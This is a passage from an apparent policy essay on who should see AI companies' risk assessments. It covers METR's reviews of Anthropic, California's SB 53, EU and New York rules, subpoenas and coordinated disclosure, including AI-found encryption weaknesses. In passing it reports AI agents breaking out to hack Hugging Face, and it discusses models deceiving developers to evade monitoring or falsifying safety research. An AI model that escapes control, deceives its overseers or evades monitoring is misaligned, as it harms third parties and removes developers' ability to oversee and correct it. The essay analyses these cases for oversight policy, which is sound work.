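- Companies could learn from one another. Competitors find it hard to share safety information in private, for social and legal reasons, so they mostly learn from what others publish. It is rarely detailed enough for them to copy.
- Scientists outside the companies could take part in setting standards. They have more to lose from a catastrophe than to gain from faster progress, so they would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed.
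- The public could judge the reviewers. If a reviewer has to show its evidence and methods, a company will find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly one.

Cotra accepts that reviewers will sometimes have to leave out trade secrets and won't have time to write everything up. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it published its methods but not its code or prompts. She still thought that a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

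The first benefit depends on the kind of evidence. If Anthropic finds a better way to catch a misbehaving model, everyone gains when a rival copies it, but copying a way to train models twice as fast could make the problem worse. Most of Cotra's examples are of the first kind and most of the November redactions are of the second, so her argument doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to redact. Her argument is even weaker for biological weapons, where the readers would include people who might use the evidence in an attack.

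The case for the other two benefits is stronger. METR published several ways of analysing the benchmark scores, and anyone who prefers the 1.4 figure to the 1.9 figure can explain why. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can do that with the redacted evidence, so most of the scientists who might notice a mistake can't check it. Reviewers do make mistakes. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration before it started its review. If METR misjudged the public signs, it could also have misjudged the private ones.

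### Anthropic's case for deep access

In October, Anthropic proposed a different approach in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it would give reviewers deep access and have them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. The aim was for reviewers to understand Anthropic's systems about as well as the company does.

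METR was the first to get this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes under the new terms. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

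Removing the veto is an improvement because a company that can only redact has to let the reviewer publish something, and the reviewer can at least disclose that passages are missing. The table shows how much the terms have varied so far.

| Review | What METR could see | What the companies could keep from the public | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, plus other private material | Passages of Anthropic's own report | Agreed that the risk was very low |
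| Automated research, May 2026 | The report and some private evidence | Internal tests and survey data, without marked redactions | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |
| Four companies, May 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning and private evidence | Any private evidence a company didn't approve | Six findings about AI agents inside the companies |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | The whole review; Anthropic removed nothing | Best guess was low risk, but the report was far from adequate |
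| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Training data, internal test scores and staff | Any private information; Anthropic removed most of the key evidence | Progress had probably doubled |

METR's record supports Anthropic's position on access. An outsider with only the public text couldn't have found the miscounted survey answer, the examples of weak monitoring or the private estimate of the speed-up. A longer public document might not have helped either, because METR could also ask staff what the numbers meant.

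In its October announcement, Anthropic promised that its reviewers would share evidence as well as conclusions. Three weeks later, METR published a study from which the company had removed most of the key evidence. So far, Anthropic has let METR learn much more than it has let METR explain publicly. But the study began before the announcement, so the new terms may work out differently.

Deep access and published evidence also depend on each other more than one would conclude from either argument. A reviewer without access can publish only what the company has already chosen to reveal. Even a reviewer who has seen everything can be wrong, and nobody can point out the error if the evidence isn't published.

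### How independent are the reviewers?

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded reviewers and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, because a bank can't send its supervisor away, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR also has few staff, and some of them have close friends at the companies they assess. SE Gyges cited METR's own disclosure that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to AI company staff, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Accountants would normally have to step aside from an audit of people they had lived with or dated.

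METR has nonetheless criticised Anthropic repeatedly and in public. It called one conclusion poorly supported and another report far from adequate, and it revealed that the August wording had hidden a close call. A reviewer that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have done this. But SE Gyges is right that METR has limited power. It can embarrass Anthropic but can't delay a release, demand a document or impose a fine.

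Under Anthropic's own criteria, reviewers shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment for its reviews, but it acknowledges on its website that AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The access probably matters more than the free use, since METR couldn't do this work without it. A reviewer in that position could soften a sentence without being corrupt, simply because it believes, perhaps correctly, that a harsher one would lose it the chance to find something worse next year.

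Recruitment creates a similar problem. The people best qualified to assess a lab's research are also the ones it would most like to hire, and six of them now work in its offices. Anthropic could agree not to recruit anyone from a review team for a year or two after the review. METR could also require its staff to report any job approach from a company they are assessing, and could disclose how many there were.

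More reviewers would help. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and other organisations. If two organisations reviewed the same evidence separately and published their own estimates, readers could see how much the estimates depend on the reviewer. But both would need the necessary skills. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Someone other than Anthropic should also choose one of the reviewers, because a company that picks all of them can replace those whose findings are most inconvenient.

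### Whether reviewers can keep a secret

Every organisation that holds a copy of a threat model is another place someone can steal it from. At the end of August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them access to publicly available AI models through METR's account. They used it for three weeks and ran up about $600,000 in usage, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. An AI developer had donated the credits, so METR didn't lose the money.

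The second incident was more relevant to confidential documents. In May, attackers probed METR's internet-facing systems and tried to reach internal data through one that METR had exposed by mistake, but failed. After an investigation with outside consultants, METR believed that nobody had obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it called both near-misses and spent more on security.

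METR deserves credit for publishing this, and AI companies have had security failures of their own. Still, a small nonprofit will struggle to defend itself against a government that wants a lab's secrets. If METR kept copies of four companies' most sensitive material, a single break-in could expose all of it.

Anthropic's arrangement avoids much of this risk, since METR's embedded staff use company equipment and don't need to take the files home. But a company can usually see what people open on its own computers, so it could learn which problems the reviewers were looking into. That is a reasonable tradeoff for the name of the format that gets past L4's filter, but not for the reviewers' own notes and drafts, which they should keep on their own systems.

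None of the METR reviews described here covered Anthropic's chapters on biological weapons, where the public-safety case for secrecy is strongest. That is understandable, because METR mostly studies misalignment and automated research. Still, METR's work has been least helpful to the readers who most need a stand-in, those who can't safely be shown the details of a filter like L4's. SecureBio would be a natural choice to review those chapters. It could start by checking whether the filters cover all the traffic they are supposed to, and publish the answer after Anthropic has fixed any gaps.

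## What should governments and regulators be shown?

METR can criticise a company's assessment but can't make the company hand one over. Governments can, and California now does. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the public can read some of what a company writes about catastrophic risk, a state agency receives some in confidence, and the rest stays in the company's files.

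### Who reads what in California

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

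Large developers must publish two kinds of document. The first is a framework that explains how they set danger thresholds, choose safeguards, use outside assessors and manage the risks of using their own models internally. They must follow it, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The second is a transparency report for each new model, due by the day of release. It must summarise the risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

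Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. No other grounds for redaction are allowed, whereas Anthropic's own policy also permits redactions for reasons it doesn't name.

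Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

The state might learn little about the invented L4 model from its transparency report, which needs to contain only summaries. The company could write that it had tested a filter and judged the remaining risk to be low. It could leave out the requests the filter missed without redacting anything, so it would not have to notify anyone. The law's ban on misleading statements might apply, unless the company had written in good faith and the wording was reasonable. But the attorney general would first have to discover the omission.

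The confidential summaries wouldn't help much, because they cover internal use and L4's main danger comes from its customers. California's officials automatically receive no more information about that kind of risk than the public does, even though public safety justifies the most redactions for biological misuse. SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies. SB 53 requires companies to keep the unredacted copies but gives no official an explicit right to see them, so the attorney general would have to use general investigative powers or sue.

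SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports that developers send it, but not the internal-use summaries. The office can forward incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the summaries. The office's annual report will cover only incidents, so an alarming summary might not reach anyone beyond the official who opens it.

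### Why the internal assessments became confidential

The July 2025 version of a California bill would have required large AI developers to publish on their websites their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection supported this because it thought the most serious risks may emerge well before a model is released, and that publication would help officials, experts and the public prepare.

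By September, amendments to the bill had replaced the assessments with summaries that only the Office of Emergency Services would receive. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the switch to confidentiality among the amendments made to address the opposition's concerns, but didn't say who had raised that concern.

At that month's hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, presented confidentiality as one of its protections for innovation, along with the right to redact trade secrets. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that sponsored the bill, said the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders. Neither said who had asked for this particular change. Winshell (2025), in *California’s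 AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported more generally that the law became weaker after lobbying by the tech industry.

The legislature justified the secrecy by finding that these documents may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That is a good reason to redact some passages, but the July draft already let companies do that. A better argument for secrecy is that even a heavily redacted report would reveal the existence of a powerful unreleased model, which can be commercially sensitive. Still, the secrecy had a serious drawback, because it also kept the harmless parts of the assessments from the public.

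Business groups objected even to confidential summaries. They called quarterly reports unnecessary and warned that the state would have to protect the reports from criminals and foreign adversaries. They also quoted advice from the governor's expert group that companies should disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully, with advance notice to people who can fix them. But that advice concerns what to do before broader disclosure, so it is a weak objection to sending a summary to one agency.

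Other provisions disappeared over the same summer. In July Wiener had agreed to make companies report the first time a model crossed one of their own danger thresholds, and to require annual independent audits from 2030. The July draft would also have made companies disclose any limits they placed on what outside assessors could tell the public or officials, including a veto over an assessor's report.

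### The law's first year

The Hugging Face hack in July 2026 was an early test of California's SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that neither the hack nor the similar breakouts that Anthropic and Meta disclosed days later triggered the law's disclosure rules, and that OpenAI itself had revealed the hack. The state said the hack didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

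The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. The July 2025 draft also included loss of control that damaged property, and any such deception outside a test designed to provoke it. A hack that cost the victim money might have qualified under that wording.

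In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI proposed covering conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That wording fits the Hugging Face hack well but would not cover a model that falsified safety research inside the company that built it, because no third party would be involved. Anthropic treats that scenario as one of its main misalignment threats, so a law based on the last incident could fail to cover a more serious one.

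A dispute over OpenAI's published framework followed in September. In the framework, which dates from May, OpenAI promises to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that the company had broken the law at least three times. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project pointed out that this older framework doesn't cover loss of control.

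The nonprofit's allegation is not a legal finding, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. But publication let a small organisation with no inside access compare a company's promise with its later reports and find an apparent mismatch. Nobody outside the state government can do the same with the internal-use summaries.

The Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymised annual reports on incidents in January 2027. The first report could be short, because the state said that the best-known incident of 2026 didn't qualify.

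On November 18, a California state report recommended that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also recommended wider incident reporting and new state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

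The state can't use shutdown powers well unless it also sees more. Under the current rules, a company has 15 days to report most critical incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An official who first hears of L4's broken filter after someone has exploited it can at best stop the next attack. An official who had read the full assessment in February could have asked why the company planned to release the model before repairing the filter.

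California has also passed two laws on auditing, but neither requires AI companies to be audited. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors, with criteria for choosing them due by May 2027, and AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors from 2029. New California laws usually take effect the following January, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would apply from 2028, by which time companies will have released several more generations of models.

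### What Europe, New York and the testing institutes receive

The European Union gets more detail about released models than California does. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way for developers to meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

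Signatories to the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to giving the European Commission's AI Office a model report by the time they put a model on the European market, although the code allows a short delay in some cases. The report describes the model, the risk assessment, the safeguards and the reasons for releasing the model. The company can redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

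If L4's company signed the code, the sentence about missed requests would therefore go to Brussels even if the company left it out of its Californian report. But the European report is due when a model goes on the market, so a company may not have to file one for a model it uses only internally. California at least receives a summary about those models.

The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, require a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

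SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of California's usual 15 days. The legislature's version set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million before signing the bill in December 2025. The law takes effect in January 2027 and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. A faster deadline helps only with events that count as incidents, and a known gap in a safeguard may not count until someone exploits it.

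The British and American governments also test models under voluntary agreements, through Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2024, CAISI, then under a different name, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. These institutes can try a safeguard themselves, whereas a regulator with only a document has to trust the company's description.

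In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could get past the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute, which had access to non-public details of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. This is good evidence that governments can find errors when companies show them sensitive material. But the public learned of these findings from OpenAI, and neither body could have delayed a release if the company had ignored them.

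| Arrangement | What a company hands over | When | Who receives it | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, public documents | Its framework, and summaries of risk assessments for released models | By release, with a yearly review of the framework | Everyone | Criticise them; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| SB 53, confidential summaries | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Read them; the law gives it no express power to demand the full assessment |
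| EU Code of Practice | A full model report, with almost no redactions | Normally by the time the model goes on the EU market | AI Office | Demand more, test the model, restrict or withdraw it, impose fines |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A public safety framework and incident reports | Within 72 hours for incidents | The public and New York State | Oversee compliance; the attorney general can seek fines |
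| US and UK testing agreements | Access to models and sometimes to safeguards | Often before release | CAISI and the AI Security Institute | Test and advise |

No authority in the table has both a full account of the internal threat models and the power to act on it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws together as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. If more states copied California's split, companies would have to fill in more forms, but officials might still not see the passages they most need.

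### What a subpoena can add

Governments can also demand documents that no reporting rule covers. In 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, subpoenaed AI companies and demanded testimony from them. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

With a subpoena, investigators can obtain the original of a redacted document, along with the drafts and messages that explain the redaction. They could, for example, obtain the account of the incident that Anthropic removed from its August report against Claude's advice, and judge whether removing it protected the public or the company. They could also question the people who made the decision, which readers of a published report cannot do.

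But investigators need to know what to ask for. SB 53 helps by requiring companies to describe what they redact. A note that a company has removed figures on filter performance gives an investigator something specific to demand, while the heading "[Appendix redacted]" in Anthropic's February report gives almost nothing. Companies must also keep the originals for five years, which matters because a subpoena can't recover a deleted document.

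The FTC and Congress would also use the material differently. The FTC can act if a company deceives its customers, so it might pursue a company that falsely claimed its filter covered all traffic. It has less reason to ask whether an honest company has underestimated the risk of a pandemic. A congressional committee considering legislation can ask that question without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. But it can also publish what it receives, and a company can do little to stop it. If a document includes details such as the format that L4's filter misses, a committee should read it in a closed session or let a few cleared staff inspect it.

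Subpoenas are slow, and companies can contest them in court. They are much more useful for investigating why Anthropic's filters were off for eleven months than for deciding whether L4 should go on sale next week. Regulators have to rely on regular reporting for decisions like that.

### Leaks and lack of expertise

The business groups were right that a government office can be an attractive target. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel agency. The government used those records to help decide whom to trust with secrets. An agency that stored every AI company's full threat models would face the same danger as METR, on a larger scale.

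Like METR's embedded staff, officials could read the documents at the company instead of taking copies. California already requires companies to keep the originals of redacted documents. If it also gave the attorney general a right to inspect those originals at the company, the attorney general could see the L4 format without the state holding a copy. The company would learn which pages the official had opened, but that matters less when the official has legal powers and doesn't depend on the company for future access.

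Sending less detail also helps, as with a tear-line. If a summary of L4's problem left out the format, someone who stole it would learn that the filter was weak but not how to get past it. SB 53 lets a company write a summary like this, but unfortunately it also lets the company write one that contains only the rating.

Expertise is a more serious problem. The Office of Emergency Services usually deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods, and an official there may not notice that a company has tested its filter on the wrong kind of question. People who would notice are scarce, and the companies want to hire them too. Since finishing their work on *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, one contributor has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI.

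Governments know more than companies about some threats. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and an AI company can't legally hold it. The US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency therefore tested Claude for nuclear risks and helped Anthropic build a filter for dangerous conversations. A company that refuses to show the government its assessment of a threat like this loses the best available reviewer.

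AI companies have most of the expertise in automated AI research, so a state agency would need to hire outside reviewers to interpret what it received. Ziosi recommends that California strengthen its ecosystem for evaluation and assessment, and describes SB 53 as a way of producing evidence for later policy. That is a reasonable aim for a first law, provided that someone who understands the evidence reads it.

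### Would companies write less honestly?

A risk report can become evidence against the company that wrote it. If L4 helps someone build a weapon in April, the victims' lawyers will want the report, because it shows that the company knew the filter missed one request in ten and decided to release the model anyway. A cautious company lawyer might suggest describing the filter as "effective, with some limitations". The regulator would then learn less, and so would the directors and engineers who rely on the same report.

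SB 53 has this problem in a milder form. Companies choose what to promise in their frameworks, and the state can penalise them for breaking those promises. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". OpenAI faced the allegation about missing risk tiers because it had promised specific tiers. A company that had promised only to "consider" loss of control would have been much harder to accuse. Without minimum standards, companies learn from every such public dispute to write vaguer frameworks, so the recommendation that the state set its own baseline is sound.

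Honest mistakes carry less legal risk, because reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Anthropic didn't know about its filter gap when it called the risk "very low" in February, so it would have a good argument for the exemption. A court might still ask whether it should have checked.

Aviation offers a way to encourage candour. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have been able to send confidential safety reports to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator will generally not impose a penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. NASA removes identifying details and publishes information that others can learn from.

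A similar rule for AI companies could protect a developer that promptly reports a gap it has just discovered, such as Anthropic's unfiltered contractor traffic. It shouldn't protect L4's company, which knows about the fault and plans to release the model anyway. The business groups asked for broader protection, with at least 60 days to correct any violation before the state could impose a penalty. That would be fair for a late form, but L4's filter would stay broken for about the same length of time.

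Penalties for hiding a problem also have to be large enough to deter companies. Suppose L4 would earn $50 million in the two months before the repair, and the attorney general would have a one in ten chance of discovering a misleading summary. The expected fine would be at most $100,000, or 0.2% of the revenue. These figures are invented, and they leave out lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation, which might worry it more. But the fine under SB 53 wouldn't by itself change the plans of a company that cared only about money.

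Anthropic argued the opposite about candour when it supported the bill, warning that without a legal requirement, labs could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. This is plausible, because a company that admits its filter has failed looks worse than a rival that says nothing. A duty that applies to every large developer reduces that disadvantage. The committee also recalled how tobacco companies concealed what they knew about cancer. They had strong reasons to fear liability and no duty to report, and more legal protection for their silence is unlikely to have helped the public.

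If someone sues an AI company that has been audited under SB 813, the court can treat the audit as relevant to the company's liability but not as conclusive. Companies therefore gain something from letting auditors look, but they don't get immunity if they ignore what the auditors find.

### When a government wants to use the finding

A government may want to use a dangerous discovery itself. The National Security Agency found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and used it for spying for years without telling the company. It warned Microsoft only after learning that someone might have stolen the tool that exploited the flaw. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and hackers published the tool the next month. In May, other hackers working for North Korea used it to spread the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. Many victims hadn't installed the fix, but they would have had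 years longer to install it if the agency had reported the flaw immediately.

AI companies could put officials in the same position. A threat model might describe a new way into a power grid, or a way to get unfiltered answers from a widely used model. An intelligence agency could want either one left unfixed. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret, but the agencies that would use a flaw help decide.

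SB 53 does little to prevent this. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. California must strongly consider the risks to public safety and national security when it forwards an incident report to the federal government, but the law does not limit what federal agencies may do with the report. The forwarding clause leaves out the internal-use summaries, which is an advantage from this point of view.

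The danger is a reason to choose the agency carefully and to limit by law what it can do with the material. A health agency that receives a biological scenario can use it to prepare tests and treatments, and has no use for the weapon. Intelligence agencies should sometimes see a scenario because they may know whether a real group is attempting the attack, but they don't need every detail to check. An agency that wants its own copy of the format that L4's filter misses should have to explain what it will do with the copy and when the company can fix the filter.

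## Should rival companies and defenders be told?

A regulator can order an AI company to fix its own safeguards, but others, such as rival companies and DNA sellers, may also have to act. If the filter on the hypothetical L4 model misses requests in a certain format, rival companies' filters may miss them too. Someone who uses L4 to plan a biological attack might still have to order DNA, and the seller could refuse the order. Neither the rival companies nor the seller need to see the whole threat model.

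### What each group needs

A rival mainly needs to hear about dangers that its own models will soon share. It should know which test revealed the problem and which safeguard failed, but it doesn't need to know how the company trained the model. With L4, the name of the format is the most useful fact for both a rival and an attacker. Cotra points out that competitors learn mostly from what others publish, which is a problem here because the company can't safely publish the name before the repair.

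Defenders need different details depending on what they can do about a threat. A DNA company needs to know which sequences or disguises to look for. Software maintainers need an exact description of the flaw. A hospital or water company usually needs to know only what to replace and how soon.

General warnings are less useful. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) covered an open letter in which more than 100 companies said that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Such a warning might persuade a hospital to spend more on security, but it doesn't identify which of its machines are vulnerable. Companies can also give defenders the AI model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to limit Astra's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first. If those testers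 maintain important software, they can find their own flaws before attackers get the same help.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Software security has a standard way of telling the right people first, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to whoever can fix it and sets a deadline, often 90 days. The software's maker confirms the flaw and releases a patch. The finder then publishes the details, sometimes after another 30 days so that users have time to install the patch. If the maker misses the deadline, the finder usually publishes anyway.

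The deadline matters because a maker who can keep a flaw secret indefinitely has little reason to fix it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. Since July 2025, it has also announced its reports within about a week of making them, naming the maker and the product but not describing the flaw.

L4's company would have found the fault in its own product, so nobody else would hold it to a deadline. An outside reviewer could do so by promising to disclose publicly after 90 days that the fault exists. This would keep the company from delaying the repair indefinitely, but it wouldn't prevent a premature release. If the 90 days began at the March release, the company could still wait until May to repair the filter.

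Disclosure gets harder when many companies have to act together. In June 2017 Google researchers told Intel, AMD and Arm about serious flaws in their processors, later named Spectre and Meltdown. The companies planned to go public on January 9, 2018, but outsiders noticed odd changes in the public code of the Linux operating system and began to work out what was wrong. The news came out six days early. Intel had told some of its customers but not the US government's cyber-emergency team, which learned of the flaws from public reports. Other researchers had found the flaws independently during the seven months before the news came out. Patches reduced the danger, but complete protection required redesigned chips.

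A disclosure deadline can do harm if nobody can fix the weakness in time. Publishing a biological weakness after 90 days would help attackers long before anyone had a vaccine. The group that redesigned toxins got DNA companies to update their screening software before it published, and even then left its most sensitive data with IBBIS, a biosecurity organization.

### The secret weaknesses in encryption

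Anthropic and OpenAI faced this problem in 2026 when each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in a joint statement on December 5 that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They restricted access to the findings and didn't name the algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

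The government had announced the discoveries three days earlier. Three US agencies said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch to post-quantum cryptography. These methods should withstand quantum computers, and their different mathematics doesn't share the weaknesses. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed a faster switch (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

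Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the finding on December 3. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse said the agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. He saw no immediate threat and didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness.

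VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the labs had been talking privately to the administration since the summer. The labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This is more alarming than the public statements but doesn't contradict them.

At least one important defender also knew: Cloudflare, which protects and delivers a large share of the world's websites. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, who runs the company, confirming that it had received a briefing. Telling Cloudflare was sensible because it can upgrade many sites at once. Academic cryptographers were in a worse position. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, wrote that they had largely stayed silent, and that he understood those who knew the details to be sworn to secrecy. NIST, the agency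 that sets civilian standards, had published one statement, which named no algorithms.

### Did withholding the names help?

The case for withholding the methods is strong, because a working method would help attackers immediately and most organisations can't replace their encryption quickly. The case for withholding the names of the algorithms is weaker, because an operator that uses two common families of encryption, such as RSA in one system and elliptic curves in another, can't tell which to replace first without them. Most organisations can still act without the names, since every organisation needs to make roughly the same switch whichever algorithm is weak.

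Outsiders soon began to guess what was at risk. Prince told people to assume that both families were. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, whom Tsai also quotes, thought that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed, while RSA might work as a stopgap. He inferred that the attack would run on ordinary computers because the news came from AI companies. He may be wrong, but a hostile intelligence agency can reason the same way. The secrecy therefore hid the method much better than it hid the likely target.

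It also left room for rumours. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) described increasingly dire speculation that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from danger. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell about 13% on December 3 and traded as low as $50,926 (Inquisitr, *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning*, 2026). By December 5 it was below $41,000, about half its November 4 price (Inquisitr, *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022*, 2026). By those figures, bitcoin had already dropped from about $82,000 to around $60,000 before December 3, so the warning probably explains only part of the loss.

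Naming the algorithms might have calmed owners of unaffected systems, but it could have made things worse for bitcoin if Valsorda was right. Bitcoin has no company that can push an update to everyone, and Standard Chartered said its decentralised governance could slow the upgrade. Some owners may have acted on the warning anyway. Hours after it, four wallets inactive since the network's first year each moved 50 bitcoin to newer, more secure addresses.

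Secrecy only gives people time to switch to post-quantum cryptography, so its value depends on how quickly they do it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Britain has kept its end-of-2030 target for its highest-priority systems, although about 70% of the country's internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. If five other labs each had a 1% chance per month of finding the weakness, the chance that at least one would find it is about 26% over six months and 91% over four years. The 1% rate is invented, and the labs might not be independent, but a secret that is useful until the summer may be nearly useless by 2030. Even a quick switch won't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded and can decrypt later.

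The NSA may soon have more control over who learns of cryptographic discoveries made with AI. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story in Geo News, cited two unnamed people who said the agency was considering a right to see significant findings first and might also require security clearances for sensitive work. They said Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. Altman thought the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead.

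The US could classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and bar them from reading it, even though they could help with the repair. The NSA's code-breakers also have a reason to want some weaknesses left unfixed, as the Windows flaw showed. In this case, though, VandeHei reported that the agency issued its public warning sooner than the companies had expected.

### Why Anthropic published the attack on HAWK

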